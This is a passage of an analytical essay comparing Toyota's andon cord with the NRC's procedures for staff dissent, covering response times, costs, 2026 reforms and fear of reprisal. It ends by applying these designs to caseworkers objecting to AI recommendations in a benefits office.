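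The team leader also has to find out why the seal didn't fit. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) cites an account by Harada, who wrote that when the andon is quiet, the leader should investigate earlier calls and prevent them from recurring. The leader might discover that one batch of seals is slightly too long. Replacing the batch would mean the next worker doesn't have to pull the cord, much as a hospital can fix an alert if somebody reads the override comments.

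This requires leaders with time to spare. Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012) reports one team leader for every eight workers at a Toyota plant in Japan. Visitors saw workers pull the cords almost constantly but saw the line stop only once.

### 2,000 pulls a week, or two

The best-known figures come from a BBC report, which Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) dates to 2008. Toyota's workers in Georgetown, Kentucky, used the cord to call for help roughly 2,000 times a week, compared with about twice a week at Ford's new truck factory in Dearborn, Michigan.

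Gemba Academy reports 5,000 pulls a day at Toyota's Kentucky plant, citing the plant's virtual tour. That is more than ten times the BBC's number. The two figures may come from different years or count different things, so neither is a precise benchmark, but the gap between Toyota and Ford is large with either figure.

Two pulls a week would mean that Ford's workers went days without a problem worth pulling the cord for, which is hard to believe of a brand-new plant. Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) attributes the low number to fear and mistrust. That is plausible, though a count of pulls can't prove it. Workers also stop calling if nobody comes. Lean Blog (2026) points out that the cord works only if a team leader is nearby and free to respond, and a company can easily copy the cord without paying for the leader. To find out which problem a plant has, a manager could pull a few cords herself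 and time the response. If help arrives within a minute and workers still don't call, fear is the more likely explanation.

### The cost of a false stop

Toyota's design limits the production time lost to false alarms. Gemba Academy says the Kentucky plant builds 2,000 vehicles a day, one every 55 seconds on each line. If each of 5,000 daily pulls stopped a line for 55 seconds, the stoppages would total about 76 hours a day across the lines. Building 2,000 vehicles takes only about 31 hours of line time, so the plant could not operate. Managers would have to discourage workers from pulling the cord, so real faults would be missed.

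More generally, let p be the chance that a suspected fault is real, and F the cost of finding it later. A call takes up a leader's time at cost c, a stop costs S, and a share s of calls end in a stop. The worker should call when

p × F > c + s × S

In an invented example, a fault costs $500 to repair later, a stop costs $1,000, the leader's time costs $1, and one call in 50 stops the line. The right-hand side is then $21, so the worker should call whenever she thinks there is more than about a 4% chance of a real fault. If every pull stopped the line immediately, the right-hand side would be at least $1,000, and she should let even a certain fault through. (The example treats every call as equally likely to stop the line. Real faults probably stop it more often than false alarms do, which makes false alarms cheaper still.)

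Many energy and construction companies give every worker stop-work authority, a formal right to halt unsafe work. Using it can be much more expensive than pulling an andon cord. If a labourer stops a crane lift because a sling looks frayed, 20 people may stand idle for half an hour, which wastes ten working hours. If the sling is sound, he has annoyed 19 colleagues and probably his supervisor, and he may say nothing next time. A company could reduce the loss to less than two working hours by sending someone to inspect the sling within five minutes. Quick inspections would probably encourage workers to use their authority more than posters about it would.

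The andon's built-in delay is suitable for defects such as a badly fitted seal, which can wait until the end of the job. A separate immediate stop is necessary wherever somebody could get hurt. For example, a crane carrying a load that might fall has to stop before the inspection.

### How the NRC hears dissent

NRC staff disagree about questions that take longer than 55 seconds to settle, such as whether a plant has properly investigated an accident. The agency has two formal procedures for these disagreements. Non-concurrence lets employees who work on or review a draft refuse to agree to it and explain why. *Fission Stories #194*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns on nuclear safety, gives the example of an inspection report on the Oconee plant in South Carolina. Ten inspectors and supervisors reviewed the draft of that report. Once the agency has adopted a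 position, anyone who disagrees has to file a differing professional opinion instead.

The NRC (2023) set out the rules for differing professional opinions in a directive. Almost any employee or contractor may file one, except commissioners and certain political staff. The dissenter describes the agency's position, the alternative, and what could go wrong if the agency keeps its position. They also rate the issue's safety significance and can list colleagues they would like on the panel.

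The panel normally has three members, one of them from the dissenter's list. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, normally from outside the office responsible for the decision, and can't be the dissenter's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. As far as possible, nobody on the panel should have helped form the disputed position. The panel writes a summary of the issues and asks the dissenter to comment on it and agree to it. This keeps the panel from answering an easier question than the one the dissenter asked. The panel is not supposed to consider the dissenter's motives or qualifications.

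The 2023 directive set these goals:

| Stage | Business days |
| --- | --- |
| Screening the objection | 10 |
| Attempt at an informal settlement | 10 |
| Forming the panel | 10 |
| Panel's report | 75 |
| Decision | 30 |
| Total | 135 |

The dissenter receives a written decision with reasons. An employee, but not a contractor, then has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's top manager, or to the commissioners if the employee's office reports to them. The agency aims to answer the appeal within 77 business days. A case that used all this time would take about 45 weeks. In the meantime, the agency's position stands, and the dissenter must still do any work it requires. But the directive lets senior managers act immediately if an objection seems to reveal an urgent danger.

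When a case closes, the dissenter can ask the agency to make the file public, but management decides what to release. The agency keeps the file for 30 years and posts closed cases on an internal website, so colleagues can usually see how the objection was resolved.

The panel is fairly independent, but its report doesn't bind anyone. The head of the office that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, normally makes the final decision. That person has an obvious reason to defend the office's work, like an insurer reviewing its own denial. An appeal goes to someone less involved, who doesn't have to form a new panel.

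Panels sometimes side with the dissenter. An employee criticised the NRC's review of how the Columbia Generating Station, a nuclear plant in Washington State, had investigated an illegal shipment. The NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) upheld at least one of his points. The panel said it "could not understand the rationale" for accepting the plant's review of how far the problem extended. Such a finding doesn't bind a manager, but it puts pressure on him because he has to explain any disagreement in writing.

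#### An objection to the new inspection rules

A recent non-concurrence shows how little outsiders may learn about a dissent, even after the case is over. NRC inspectors who find a shortcoming at a plant must decide whether it is "more than minor", which affects how the agency follows it up. In a paper to the commissioners, NRC staff proposed changing this test and cutting back routine inspections. They acknowledged in the paper that someone had filed a non-concurrence about the change to the test, and said they had considered this view. The agency did not make the objection or its reply public.

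The commissioners approved the changes on 25 March 2026, according to *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The firm's *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) calls them the most substantial revisions since the oversight process began in 2000, with about 38% less spent on safety inspections.

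The objection therefore did not prevent the change. It may still have improved the wording of the new test, the staff may have had a convincing answer, or nobody may have taken it seriously. An outsider would need the objection, the reply and the drafts to tell these possibilities apart. At least the commissioners knew that someone had dissented.

### Did the procedures work?

In 2018 the NRC reviewed both procedures. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) collected more than 400 concerns from earlier surveys and from interviews with managers, dissenters and outside groups. Dissenters mostly doubted that the procedures led to good decisions, while the managers who decided the cases mostly complained about the time they took.

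The NRC's tracking data confirmed the managers' complaint that cases were slow, but contained nothing that could test the dissenters' concerns. A reform based on such data will naturally focus on speed.

Harrison also found wide agreement that the NRC should keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff should have a formal way to disagree and get an answer. I think that is fair to employees but too lenient a standard for oversight. If ten years of expert objections had changed nothing, people living near a reactor would want to know whether the experts were always wrong or nobody was really listening.

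The NRC could investigate this with the files it already keeps, about 50 at most for five years of cases. Engineers from outside the agency could read the objection and technical evidence in each file, without seeing the decision, and say what they would have done. If they sided with the dissenter in 20 cases and the NRC had done so in three, the agency would have a serious problem. Disagreements among the engineers would help show how contested the decisions were.

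#### Fear of reprisal

Even a good panel can help only if someone files an objection. An internal study, released in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), concluded that perceptions of reprisal may keep employees from raising concerns. It found no conclusive evidence that reprisal was pervasive or that the agency had a "chilled" work environment, where people reasonably believe that speaking up is discouraged or will be punished. The study treats perception as equal in importance to reality, because an employee who wrongly believes she was denied a promotion for objecting will still stop objecting, and so may the colleagues she tells.

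Lochbaum (2018) draws the stronger conclusion in his title, *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. He also notes that the study's author had managed both dissent procedures for many years and retired the month the study circulated. She knew the procedures unusually well and had reasons both to defend them and to want them improved.

The survey figures are worrying, though they need careful interpretation. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, 13% of NRC staff said in 2015 that they could not disclose a suspected violation of law without fear of reprisal, a share that had risen every year since 2010. Only 15% would be willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion, and 53% said their co-workers would not use non-concurrence.

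The other 85% may have had reasons besides fear. Some would expect to settle the matter with their supervisor, as the NRC recommends, and others might not want to spend months on a case. The 13% is harder to explain in these ways because that question was about fear. Both figures are more than ten years old and come from an advocacy group's selection of the results. Still, NRC employees had a formal right to object, with paid time to prepare their case and a rule against retaliation, and many of them expected not to use it. A construction company that has only announced a stop-work policy should not assume its workers feel any freer to object.

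### The 2026 reforms

The NRC began to overhaul both procedures in March 2026. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress had told it to make the effect of a dissent on decisions and schedules proportionate to the dissent's safety significance. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that supports new nuclear technology, similarly argued after a workshop with former commissioners, senior managers and staff that dissent should not take up disproportionate resources.

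Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the NRC aims to process a non-concurrence in 11 to 15 business days, down from 59, and a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21, down from 135. A new screening tool ranks each objection by its safety significance, and staff first check whether the agency has already dealt with the same issue. Reviewers will work only on the dissent until they finish reviewing it, instead of fitting it around their normal duties as they did before.

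Hearing dissent at the NRC could take months. On 6 October 2008, an employee filed an objection to how the agency was closing a safety issue that affected many reactors. The NRC appointed a panel four weeks later, but documents in the NRC (2010) file show that managers were still preparing the appeal in mid-July 2009, more than nine months after he filed. The delay prolonged the risk if he was right and, if he was wrong, the uncertainty for everyone who had to plan around the decision.

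Much of the time saving may not reduce the quality of the reviews. If a panel member used to spend a quarter of her time on a dissent, 75 business days contained only about 19 days of work, which would nearly fit into the new schedule. The agency's two pilot cases took an average of 7.5 business days, but both were non-concurrences, so they don't show that a three-person panel can properly investigate a complicated technical dispute in 21 days.

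The savings in staff time are probably small. Nuclear News reports that employees use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. If all ten cases needed a panel, and each of its three members worked on nothing else for 75 days, the panels would take 2,250 working days, or about ten full-time staff in an agency of roughly 2,800. The actual time must have been much lower, so the better argument for reform is that slow answers hold up decisions.

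Ranking objections by safety significance makes sense when a dissent is about something like the wording of a form, but it is riskier when the dissenter argues that the agency underestimates a danger. If the person doing the ranking relies on the agency's current estimate, they will rate the objection as minor because the agency disagrees with it. One solution would be to rank objections by how serious the problem would be if the dissenter were right. The 2008 objector might then get a full panel, while a complaint about formatting still would not.

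The reform also comes when independent reviewers are harder to find. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that the agency lost 510 employees in 16 months, many of them senior experts, and hired only 59. A specialised dispute may need three people who understand the subject but didn't work on the original decision. Staff may also be more nervous about dissent. ProPublica reports that President Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 after he spoke out about the importance of the agency's independence, the first time a president had removed an NRC commissioner. The dissent procedures don't cover commissioners, however, and his case doesn't show that ordinary employees have suffered for using them.

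### What happens before anyone answers

The most important difference between the two designs is what happens if nobody responds to the objection. A Toyota line stops if the team leader doesn't come, but the NRC's position stays in force if a manager is slow to answer a differing professional opinion.

| | Andon cord | Non-concurrence | Differing professional opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objection to | A fault in the work at hand | A draft document | A position the agency has adopted |
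| While nobody has answered | The line stops at the fixed position | The signer normally waits, but in 2018 could go ahead for a "compelling reason" | The position stands |
| Goal for an answer | Within the current job, under a minute in Kentucky | 11 to 15 business days | 11 to 21 business days |
| Who bears the cost of delay | The company | The people waiting for the document | Anyone at risk if the dissenter is right |

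When a team leader doesn't respond to a worker's call, Toyota loses money within a minute, so the company has a strong reason to provide enough leaders. An NRC manager who delays responding to a dissent has much less to lose, and the dissenter can only wait or complain. Written deadlines partly make up for this weaker incentive, but the agency often missed its earlier deadlines.

Suspending every disputed position in the same way would be unwise for the NRC. With a 135-day procedure, any employee could have blocked a decision for half a year by filing a form, and some would have been tempted to do so for strategic reasons, such as opposition to a whole class of reactors. Under the actual rules, a differing professional opinion brings no automatic delay, so employees have little to gain from filing one in bad faith. The agency can also refuse to reopen an issue it has already considered unless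 there is significant new information. Toyota can tolerate an automatic halt because a worwho pulls the cord out of spite has less than a minute before the leader arrives and sees that nothing is wrong.

The cord is therefore best for fast work where a second person can quickly check the problem and a short pause does little harm. A panel is better when competent people read the same evidence and disagree, since a team leader with 40 seconds could only guess. Slow judgements with irreversible consequences are more difficult, and for these it would be better to combine the two by pausing only the irreversible action and giving the panel a short deadline.

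Toyota and the NRC developed these designs for human work, and an organisation that uses AI recommendations would need to adapt them. The benefits office could start by having the software take a claimant out of the overnight job when the caseworker objects to ending the payment. A team leader would then have until the end of the next day to respond, and if he didn't, the payment would continue. At 80 refusals a month, he would get about four a day, which would take him an hour a day at 15 minutes each.

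The team leader could call the employer to check whether a wage was counted twice. If the caseworker thinks an illness justifies an exception to the rules and the team leader disagrees, the file could go to a small panel. One member would be chosen from the caseworker's list, and no member would have worked on the case. The payment would continue for up to two weeks while the panel decides. A caseworker who dislikes all terminations could abuse this by objecting to everything, but the team leader would see her objections first, and the panel could refuse to hear the same argument again without new facts.

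The team leader would also need quiet hours to look for the causes of past objections. If six caseworkers in one week report that wages were counted twice, he should ask the software team to compare employers' names and pay dates before the system makes another recommendation. If the office fills those hours with more files, it will save on his salary, but its caseworkers will have to catch the same error again next month.
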